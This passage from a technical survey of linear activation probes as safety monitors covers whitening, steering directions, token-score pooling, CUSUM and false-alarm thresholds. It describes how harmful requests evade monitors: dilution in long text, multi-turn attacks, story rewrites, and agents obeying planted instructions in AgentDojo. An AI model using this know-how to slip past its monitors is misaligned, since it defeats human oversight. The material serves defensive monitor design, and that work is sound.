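The gain in the table depends on one factor multiplying every coordinate. If the coordinates had independent heavy tails, a score that summed thousands of them with similar weights would be close to Gaussian, and normalizing the activation's length would achieve little. The whitened lengths of held-out benign activations can help distinguish the two cases. With 4,096 Gaussian coordinates of variance one, the squared length is almost always within a few hundred of 4,096. With a shared factor and three degrees of freedom, the middle 98% of squared lengths would range from about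 360 to 36,000.

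## Whitening, spurious cues and causal directions

Compared with the plain mean difference, the Fisher direction puts less weight on directions in which activations vary a lot and more on those in which they vary little. This matters when the training data contain a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the hazard there but not in real traffic. For example, if a designer collects hazardous requests from one website and benign ones from another, a probe may learn to recognize each site's formatting. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether whitening reduces or worsens this problem.

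### Why ordinary probes favour loud features

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that whitening helps. Their argument starts with the maximum-margin direction, which logistic regression approaches when the training data are perfectly separable. It is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary.

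Short weight vectors favour loud features. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. To make the score vary by 1, the weight has to be 0.1 on the first axis or 1 on the second. The first choice adds 0.01 to the squared length of the weight vector, and the second adds 1. In general, let $l_k$ be the variance along axis $k$, and let $v_k$ be the weight on that axis multiplied by the standard deviation along it. The squared length is then

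$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{l_k},$$

so the same contribution to the score costs less where the variance is high. Logistic regression with an ordinary squared penalty has the same bias, because its penalty is a multiple of this sum. Whitening sets every $l_k$ to 1 and removes the bias.

Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 training examples. A genuine feature has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A false cue is five times as large but matches the class in only 90% of training examples. The other coordinates are noise. In the test data, the cue matches the class half the time, so it does not help predict the class. Without whitening, the probe relied heavily on the cue and used the noise coordinates to memorize the training examples where the cue did not match the class. With whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect when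 there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still much higher than without whitening when there were more.

They also derive the weights that the whitened maximum-margin probe approaches as the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow. With the simulation's settings, the weights are 0.97 on the genuine feature and 0.004 on the cue. Switching the genuine feature from one class to the other changes the score by about 1.95, while switching the cue changes it by 0.04.

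Whitening works here because the cue is less reliable than the genuine feature. In the training data, the genuine feature separates the class means by 20 within-class standard deviations and the cue by 2.6. If the cue matched the class every time, it would also separate the means by 20 standard deviations, and whitening would make the two equally influential. The probe would then perform at chance whenever the two features disagreed.

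The result also depends on a good covariance estimate. When whitening uses the sample covariance, the formula for the limiting weights implies an error rate of about 16% with 1% more noise coordinates than examples, and almost no errors with twice as many noise coordinates as examples. Holstege and colleagues avoid this failure by using nonlinear shrinkage.

### Results on biased datasets

Holstege and colleagues also tested whitening on three datasets with known spurious cues. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and about 95% of the training images of each kind show that kind's usual background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the data than the men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and negation words are a cue for contradiction.

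The main measure was accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the difference was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation is not a prominent feature and that the task may require it.

On Waterbirds, full whitening did 23.6 points better than rescaling each coordinate to variance one without removing correlations. Whitening added less when combined with other methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues, and in one combination on MultiNLI it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points.

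These experiments used image models and BERT-type text encoders fine-tuned on the same biased datasets. That fine-tuning may have made the cues stronger than they would be in the activations of a general-purpose language model. The experiments also measured accuracy, not the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate.

### Why unregularized probes favour quiet features

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study least-squares probes, which predict a number from an activation. When the number is a label for one of two classes, the unregularized probe is Fisher's discriminant, so their argument also applies to whitening. On each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

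$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{l_k+\lambda/n},$$

where $c_k$ is the sample covariance between the activation's coordinate on that axis and the target, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. With no penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

Even an axis unrelated to the target has a small sample covariance with it by chance. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance one, it is typically about 0.011 times the axis's standard deviation, so the unregularized weight is about 0.011 divided by the standard deviation. This weight is about 0.001 for a standard deviation of 10 and 1.1 for a standard deviation of 0.01. A ridge of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ hardly changes the first weight but reduces the second to about 0.00009.

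A large weight on a quiet axis may have little effect on the score, because the activation varies little along that axis. In this example, both axes add the same small amount of noise to the score. But the quiet axis largely determines the weight vector's direction, which becomes a problem when someone uses that vector to change the model's behaviour.

### Swapping birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask Llama-2-7B to complete the birth year of a named person born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes for birth year to 8,000 activations from layer 8, each with 4,096 coordinates. Then they paired people and, in the first person's activation, replaced the coordinate along the probe direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction to represent birth year, this replacement should move its answer toward the second person's decade.

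The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer after the swap and the second person's true decade. The comparison method, Distributed Alignment Search, finds a direction by directly optimizing the effect of the swap.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to causally fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
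| Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Causally fitted | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The prediction error is measured on the training data, for a target with variance one. The unregularized probe predicts birth year best, but swapping along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge probe works almost as well as the causally fitted direction, although Emneby and colleagues used intervention results to choose its penalty. Even the best direction gives only partial control, since its loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 decades.

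Part of the difference comes from the size of the swaps. Activations have a variance of 0.021 along the unregularized direction, so a swap along it typically moves the activation by about 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the ridge direction and 4.1 for the causally fitted one. A larger push might have changed the answer, but Emneby and colleagues used only values that occur naturally, because unnatural ones can activate pathways the model never normally uses.

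They also searched for a useful direction among combinations of the 100 principal axes with the largest unregularized weights, in case axes that were useless individually were useful together. They found none, but these axes accounted for only 35% of the total squared weight.

The best ridge direction largely ignored the principal axis with the highest variance, even though that axis had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. As the ridge penalty grows, the weight on each principal axis becomes proportional to that axis's covariance with the target, so a high-variance axis uncorrelated with the target gets no weight.

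### Quiet directions can still be informative

When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the prompts, the unregularized probe's error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28, so it was also the better predictor on new data.

More data could reverse that ranking. For Gaussian data, the unregularized probe's error should be about $1-p/n$ times the best possible linear error on the training data and $1/(1-p/n)$ times it on new data. With $p=4{,}096$ coordinates and $n=6{,}400$ prompts, the probe's errors on training and new data both imply a best possible error of about 0.14, half the ridge probe's error. The quiet directions therefore probably contain real information about birth year, even if the model doesn't use it to answer. A different ridge penalty might also predict better, since the researchers chose this one for its causal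 effect.

Their second experiment shows more clearly that a probe can predict accurately even when its directions have little causal effect. It used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, whose probabilities the researchers could calculate exactly. On sequences the transformer had not seen, the unregularized probe predicted those probabilities with about one eleventh of the ridge probe's error (0.00043 versus 0.0049). But changing the activations along the unregularized probe's directions had virtually no effect on the transformer's output.

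### Loud cues and quiet cues

Holstege and colleagues measure predictions after a false cue stops working, whereas Emneby and colleagues measure the effect of changing activations. Both results follow because the Fisher direction depends only on how many standard deviations apart the class means are, not on a feature's scale.

Suppose a genuine feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the hazard shifts it by 3. An independent false cue separates the training classes by 1.5 standard deviations, but the separation disappears after deployment. The cue can be loud, with a standard deviation of 10 and a shift of 15, or quiet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shift of 0.15. For Gaussian activations with known means and variances, the hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are:

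| False cue | Direction | Hit rate in training | Hit rate after the cue disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Mean difference | 22% | 1% |
| Loud | Fisher | 85% | 64% |
| Quiet | Mean difference | 75% | 75% |
| Quiet | Fisher | 85% | 64% |

The Fisher direction gives the same results for both cues. The quiet cue barely affects the mean-difference score, but the loud one dominates it and makes it useless after deployment. Whitening therefore helps when the false cue is loud, but makes results worse when it is quiet.

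A more reliable quiet cue would reduce the Fisher direction's hit rate further. If the cue separated the training classes by six standard deviations, that hit rate would fall to 16% once the cue disappeared, while the mean difference would still catch 75% of hazards. A ridge reduces the influence of quiet cues but restores some of the influence of loud ones, so no single amount of regularization protects against both.

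### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the measurements, and a brain–computer interface needs one to read a patient's brain signals. A surgeon trying to find where a brain function originates needs a pattern, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes.

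*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two measurements,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance. Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). But a change in the signal affects only the first measurement, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second measurement is a suppressor variable, meaning that it contains no signal itself but helps remove noise from another measurement. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

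To convert a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance matrix of the measurements. For the Fisher direction, this gives

$$\Sigma w_F = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta,$$

which is the mean difference. The total covariance gives a positive multiple of the same vector. In the earlier cloud with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, multiplying the Fisher direction (5, −4) by the covariance matrix gives (9, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference of (3, 0).

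The distinction also matters for removing information from activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that removing the filter direction disables only one detector, whereas removing the pattern direction removes the linear information. In the two-measurement example, removing the component along (1, −1) leaves the sum $s + 2d$, which still contains the signal. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only the disturbance.

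### A worst-case argument for the mean difference

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A designer who wants to steer usually doesn't know which linear function of the activations the model itself uses. The labels may also be wrong, or may describe something slightly different from the model's concept. The research group EleutherAI proves that the mean difference is the best choice in the worst case, assuming that the model's unknown function would predict the labels better than a constant would.

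We first show that the weights $\beta$ of any such function satisfy $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. Suppose that $\beta^\top\delta \le 0$, so that the average score is no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. For the usual convex losses, replacing every score by its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Moving both class averages to the overall average cannot increase it either, because this either leaves the scores unchanged or raises those of positive examples and lowers those of negative ones. A constant would then do at least as well as the function, which contradicts the assumption.

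Adding the mean difference $\delta$ to an activation therefore always raises the unknown score. Only positive multiples of $\delta$ guarantee this. For example, if the mean difference is (3, 0) and the unknown weights are (1, 2), adding (3, 0) raises the score by 3, but adding the Fisher direction (5, −4) lowers it by 3.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, which could be arbitrarily small. It also assumes that the model uses a linear function of the activations. In practice, steering is often unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits. Steering along the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along that direction.

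### Detection and steering along the ridge path

Sadeghi and Becker tested both uses along the ridge path, on which a larger $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. They measured how well each direction detected true statements or positive reviews, and how much the model's answers changed when they added it to the activations. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each direction before adding it so that all had the same small effect on the model's predictions for 200 neutral sentences.

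In all three models, detection was best when $\lambda$ was about one to three times the average within-class variance. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was between 10 and 316 times that variance, which makes the direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering with the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful.

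Most of the pattern can be explained by a simple model in which a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. A good detector then steers poorly because it points largely in other directions. Under the limit on side effects, a push along the detector could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference, which was too little to make up for the wide angle between them. Across the directions tested, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00.

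However, the plain mean difference was not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially had a 27% to 56% stronger effect, but this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

An operator can use one direction to detect and another to intervene. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. In Llama, steering every question along the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points on uncertain wrong answers, but also by 7.5 points on questions that the model had answered correctly. When they steered only the questions that a probe flagged, the increases were 29 and 2.5 points. Steering every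 question more weakly, so that abstentions on correctly answered questions also rose by 2.5 points, gave an increase of 25 points on the uncertain wrong answers. The advantage of steering only flagged questions was larger in Qwen, at 25 points compared with 12, and small in Gemma. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked about as well overall as using the probe.

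### When a loud cue contaminates the mean difference

The mean difference describes how the labelled examples differ, which may not be the same as the concept the model uses. In the loud-cue example, the hazard shifts the genuine feature by 3 and the cue by 15, so the mean difference is (3, 15). Removing this direction from the activations makes the two training means equal, but it leaves about 98% of the length of the genuine shift, (3, 0), and the model could still use what remains.

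A small independent experiment suggests that this can happen in practice. The researcher looked for directions that represent refusal in Gemma-2 and removed them while the model ran. Removing the plain mean difference should have lowered the refusal rate, but raised it by 3 percentage points. The researcher then removed the highest-variance within-class component from the activations and recomputed the mean difference. Removing this new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

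In Llama-3, the same correction made little difference for sycophancy and slightly weakened the effect for refusal. The experiment covered only two behaviours in four model families, so it doesn't show how often a loud cue causes the problem. It does suggest that correcting for covariance can sometimes help to find a causal direction as well as a good detector.

### A monitor that only detects

A monitor that only raises alarms never changes the activations, so it doesn't matter whether changing them along its direction would affect the model. In the experiment with the small transformer, the causally useless probe was by far the better detector. A designer should therefore choose the amount of regularization by the hit rate on held-out data at the permitted false-alarm rate, not by steering results.

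For the same reason, a high hit rate doesn't show that the monitor has found the mechanism behind a behaviour. An operator who wants to suppress the behaviour needs to test suppression separately, starting with a direction close to the mean difference.

Causal relevance could still help a detector cope with reworded requests. If the model needs a feature to produce a harmful answer, that feature should be present whenever it produces one, however the request is worded. A feature that merely accompanied the hazard in the training data may disappear when someone rewords the request. None of these experiments tested whether causally effective directions make better detectors on reworded requests.

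### When the data shift

Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this weakness, because both contain the same spurious cues. Real traffic can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to wording. Kramár and colleagues found that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are also difficult for language models.

Quiet directions are particularly sensitive to small changes in the activations. In the quiet-cue example, suppose deployment adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both coordinates. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the Fisher direction's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 17.5%, because the noise is five times the quiet coordinate's original standard deviation. The mean difference's rate rises only to 1.9%.

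A ridge protects against this kind of change. Adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to every coordinate changes the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma+\lambda I$, so the ridge direction is the Fisher direction for the noisier activations. In the example, a ridge of 0.25 keeps the false-alarm rate at 1.9% after the shift, but it lowers the hit rate on data like the training set from 85% to 76%.

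A shift in covariance can also change whether two probes agree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements, using the similarity

$$\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1}\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The paper concludes that it captures how far two probes agree in their ability to separate the classes, whereas the ordinary cosine between their weights ignores how the activations vary.

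For example, two probes with weights (0.1, 3) and (−0.1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.8. If the first variance rises to 10,000, the correlation becomes −0.83, so the probes tend to rank inputs in opposite orders. A designer can calculate this correlation from unlabelled traffic, but needs labelled examples to find out which probe is right.

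EleutherAI notes that the mean difference has been unusually robust at detecting concepts when the data shift, and leaves the explanation to future work. This may be partly because the mean difference puts little weight on quiet directions. That would not help against a loud cue, which reduced its hit rate to 1% in the earlier example.

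## Combining token scores over a conversation

So far, each request has had a single score. In practice, the designer has to combine thousands of token scores into one decision about a request or conversation. The best method depends on how many tokens carry evidence of the hazard and how strongly their scores are correlated.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the hazard affects every token of a conversation and the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent within each class. The probability density of the whole conversation is then the product of its tokens' densities. The likelihood ratio is also a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

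$$\log\Lambda(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^n \log\Lambda(x_t).$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector compares this sum with a threshold. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, each term is the token's Fisher score plus a constant, so the best detector adds up the Fisher scores. Averaging the scores gives the same alarms if all conversations have the same length.

Adding $n$ scores multiplies the gap between the class means by $n$ but the standard deviation by only $\sqrt n$, so $d'$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single token with a $d'$ of 0.3 is almost useless, with a hit rate of 2%. Adding the scores of a hundred such tokens gives a $d'$ of 3 and a hit rate of 75%.

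### Correlated tokens

Real tokens from one conversation are correlated, however. If every pair of token scores has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times as large as for independent scores, and

$$d'_n = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

For 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the gain is about 3 instead of 10. The hundred weak tokens then have a combined $d'$ of 0.91 and catch 8% of hazards. A longer conversation would hardly help, since the gain can never exceed $1/\sqrt\rho$, or 3.16. (If the correlation fades with distance, as it probably does in real text, distant tokens add more than this formula suggests.)

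Correlation between token scores can be useful when the hazard affects only part of a conversation. Suppose the hazard raises the scores of 20 known tokens out of 100 by one standard deviation. Averaging those 20 scores gives a $d'$ of 2.63. Fisher's discriminant, applied to all 100 scores, also subtracts a fraction of the other 80, which cancels much of the fluctuation they share with the 20 and raises $d'$ to 4.26. But if the hazard raised all 100 scores, the same subtraction would cancel most of the signal too, and $d'$ would be 0.43, compared with 3.03 from averaging all 100.

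### Short hazards in long conversations

Averaging works poorly when the hazard is short. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 independent tokens, of which 20 are hazardous with a $d'$ of 1 each. In units of a single score's standard deviation, those 20 tokens raise the mean by 20/10,000, or 0.002. The standard deviation of the mean is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, so $d'$ is 0.2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaging detects 1.7% of these hazards. If the designer knew which 20 tokens to average, $d'$ would be $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47, and the hit rate would be 98%.

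If $k$ of $n$ tokens are hazardous, the mean score has sensitivity $kd'/\sqrt n$. Attackers can therefore hide a request from an averaging monitor by surrounding it with harmless text.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic described this weakness in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They were trying to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tested, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model.

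### Repeated chances for a false alarm

The opposite approach is to raise an alarm whenever any single token scores above a threshold, which amounts to using the maximum score. Every token is then another chance for a false alarm. If each of $n$ independent opportunities has a false-alarm rate of $p$, the rate for the whole conversation is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per opportunity gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five independent opportunities, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping the total at 5% over ten opportunities requires a rate of about 0.5% for each. If the opportunities are dependent, the total for $n$ opportunities with rate $p$ each can be anywhere from $p$, when all the false alarms coincide, to $np$ (or 100%, if that is smaller), when no two coincide.

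The inflation also grows with conversation length. If a threshold on the maximum token score has a 1% false-alarm rate for conversations of 100 independent tokens, the same threshold has a 63% rate for conversations of 10,000.

Opportunities can also be repeated attempts at a task. Gao used the AgentDojo benchmark to test monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow an attacker's instructions planted in the data it reads. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget per case, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. A comparison monitor that used only information visible outside the model caught 5 of 14 such cases with one attempt per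 case, but 2 of 38 with ten attempts per case and a higher threshold to compensate. There are too few cases to estimate the hit rates precisely.

### Windows between the mean and the maximum

A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and use the highest average. The table applies this to the earlier example of 20 hazardous tokens among 10,000, assuming that the windows do not overlap and that the hazard starts at the beginning of one. Each threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate for the whole conversation.

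| Window length | $d'$ in the most affected window | Threshold, in standard deviations | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum) | 1.00 | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.42 | 7% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 26% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.11 | 65% |
| 50 | 2.83 | 3.89 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.72 | 5% |
| 10,000 (mean) | 0.20 | 2.33 | 1.7% |

The maximum does no better than the mean here, because some of the 10,000 benign tokens score higher by chance than a typical hazardous token. A window of the right length works far better than either. Since the designer doesn't know where a hazard will begin, the window normally slides one token at a time. This creates more chances for a false alarm and raises the threshold to about 4.6, so the hit rate for 20-token windows falls to roughly one half.

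The maximum works better for a hazard that appears at a single token with an extreme score. If that token's score averages six standard deviations above the benign mean, the maximum catches 89% of such hazards, while 20-token windows catch about 1%. But if benign scores were heavy-tailed, the maximum would need a much higher threshold.

Scoring a conversation by its highest window average is the generalized likelihood-ratio test for a hazard of known length and unknown position. If all positions are equally likely, the best detector instead averages the windows' likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the exponential of the summed evidence from the window's tokens, so the few highest-scoring windows dominate this average too.

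No single rule did best in experiments on ordinary text classification either. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, a 2026 paper on detecting environmental, social and governance topics, found that the last token alone worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks. Sadeghi and Becker found that the maximum did worse than the last token in all six of their combinations of model and task, with AUROC lower by up to 0.10. Averaging made no statistically significant difference. They fitted their directions at the last token, so the result may only mean that those directions do not transfer to other positions.

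### Learned weights

Attention-weighted pooling lets the activations determine how much each token counts. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top x_t}\,v^\top x_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top x_t}}.$$

The direction $v$ gives each token's score, the direction $q$ sets its weight, and training fits both. A simpler version, which *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls the softmax probe, sets the weights from the token scores themselves. Attention pooling takes little memory to run during a conversation, because the monitor stores only the two running sums.

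If $q$ picks out the right tokens, this method needs no fixed window length. But the weights always sum to one, so a long conversation can still dilute the signal. For 20 hazardous tokens to receive half the total weight in a 100-token request, each needs four times the weight of an ordinary token. In a conversation of a million tokens, each needs about 50,000 times the weight. Training on short requests does little to push the probe toward such an extreme difference.

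### A running total for hazards of unknown length

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for detecting a change at an unknown time. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios $\ell_t$ but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1}+\ell_t).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ passes a threshold. Because of the resets, $G_t$ equals the largest total from any starting point up to the current token, so the designer doesn't have to choose a window length. In the example, $\ell_t$ averages −0.5 at benign tokens and +0.5 at hazardous ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation, the method detects roughly 40% of the 20-token hazards, somewhat fewer than a sliding window of exactly the right length would.

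*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to attacks that build up over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of benign conversations. The paper cites a proof that CUSUM minimizes detection delay at a given false-alarm rate, but the proof applies to true log-likelihood ratios, whose average is negative in benign conversations. SafeDream's adjusted scores instead average zero, so the total can rise by chance in a long benign conversation. Subtracting somewhat more than the benign average would prevent this.

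Better token scores may matter more than a better way of accumulating them. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures the delay, in tokens, between the start of a hallucination and the detector's alarm. A nonlinear detector that scored each token separately reduced the delay to 18 tokens. Accumulating evidence accounted for only about a quarter of the full method's improvement over a linear baseline.

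### Gemini probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested several of these rules on prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except 41 multi-turn attacks. They built the long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

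For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They set thresholds to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. On long prompts, the results were:

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
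| Linear | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Weighted average of the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | Sum of maxima from ten learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | Maxima and minima of learned scores | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average of the whole prompt | 1.3% | 1.2% |

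The linear probe with a moving average differs from the linear mean probe only in how it combines token scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced it. At each token, the new average is half the current score plus half the previous average, and the final score is the highest average reached. For independent tokens, this average varies as much as a mean of three scores, so the probe behaves much like one that takes the maximum token score. On Anthropic's biological-weapons data, it did far better than the mean and performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. On Gemini, it detected nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Its overall weighted error was 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the mean probe.

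Rolling attention had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary attention. Both first pass the activations through the same kind of small neural network, so the fall in the share of long attacks missed, from 88% to 3%, is good evidence that windows help. The comparison with linear probes is less fair, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a separate set of tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers' logistic regression reached 0.94.

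AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived on its own at taking maxima over tokens. The resulting probe had an overall error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from that of rolling attention. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, but not to train them.

Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem for ordinary attention, but took 22 times as much compute. The results also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues set it by giving missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, rolling attention missed 10% of long attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and the AlphaEvolve design missed 30% with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Windows don't help much when the evidence in each token is weak. At the original threshold, rolling attention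 still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### Smoothing and weighting in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe makes a prediction at every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training pushes the prediction for those words toward 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

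They weight the training loss at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score. A token with a score of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

The smoothed score is the average of the last 16 token scores, which keeps a single high score from causing an alarm. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

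They tested both choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. The probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was harmful and the probe never raised an alarm. With both smoothing and weighting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Either one alone also lowered the success rate, but by less. The paper shows these separate effects only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

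Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. Weighting the loss also worked better than training on the highest score reached so far, which adjusts the probe using only one token per exchange. Cunningham and colleagues cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the probe on prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

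## Setting the threshold and measuring what is caught

However a monitor combines its token scores, the operator must choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget $\alpha$. The obvious method is to score a sample of benign units and pick the lowest threshold that at most a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. This exceeds the budget about half the time, because a sample contains too few high scores about as often as it contains too many. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 benign scores each and set a threshold for a 5% budget on each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less, and cross-validation did no better.

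### An order statistic as the threshold

Their remedy is to set the threshold somewhat higher, using a rule that assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores. The operator sorts the scores of $n$ held-out benign units from lowest to highest and uses the $k$th score, called the $k$th order statistic, as the threshold.

To find the right $k$, let $q$ be the score that a new benign unit exceeds with probability exactly $\alpha$. The false-alarm rate is above $\alpha$ only if the threshold is below $q$, which means that at least $k$ of the $n$ held-out scores are below $q$. Each score is below $q$ with probability $1-\alpha$. If the units are independent, the number below $q$ follows a binomial distribution, so

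$$P(\text{false-alarm rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}.$$

The operator chooses the smallest $k$ for which this probability is at most $\delta$. With $\delta$ = 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that the monitor stays within its budget. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but the guarantee still holds with ties if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

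The strictest choice is $k=n$, the highest benign score in the sample. The sum then has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is the probability that all $n$ scores are below $q$. If even this is larger than $\delta$, no score in the sample will do. The minimum sample is therefore

$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

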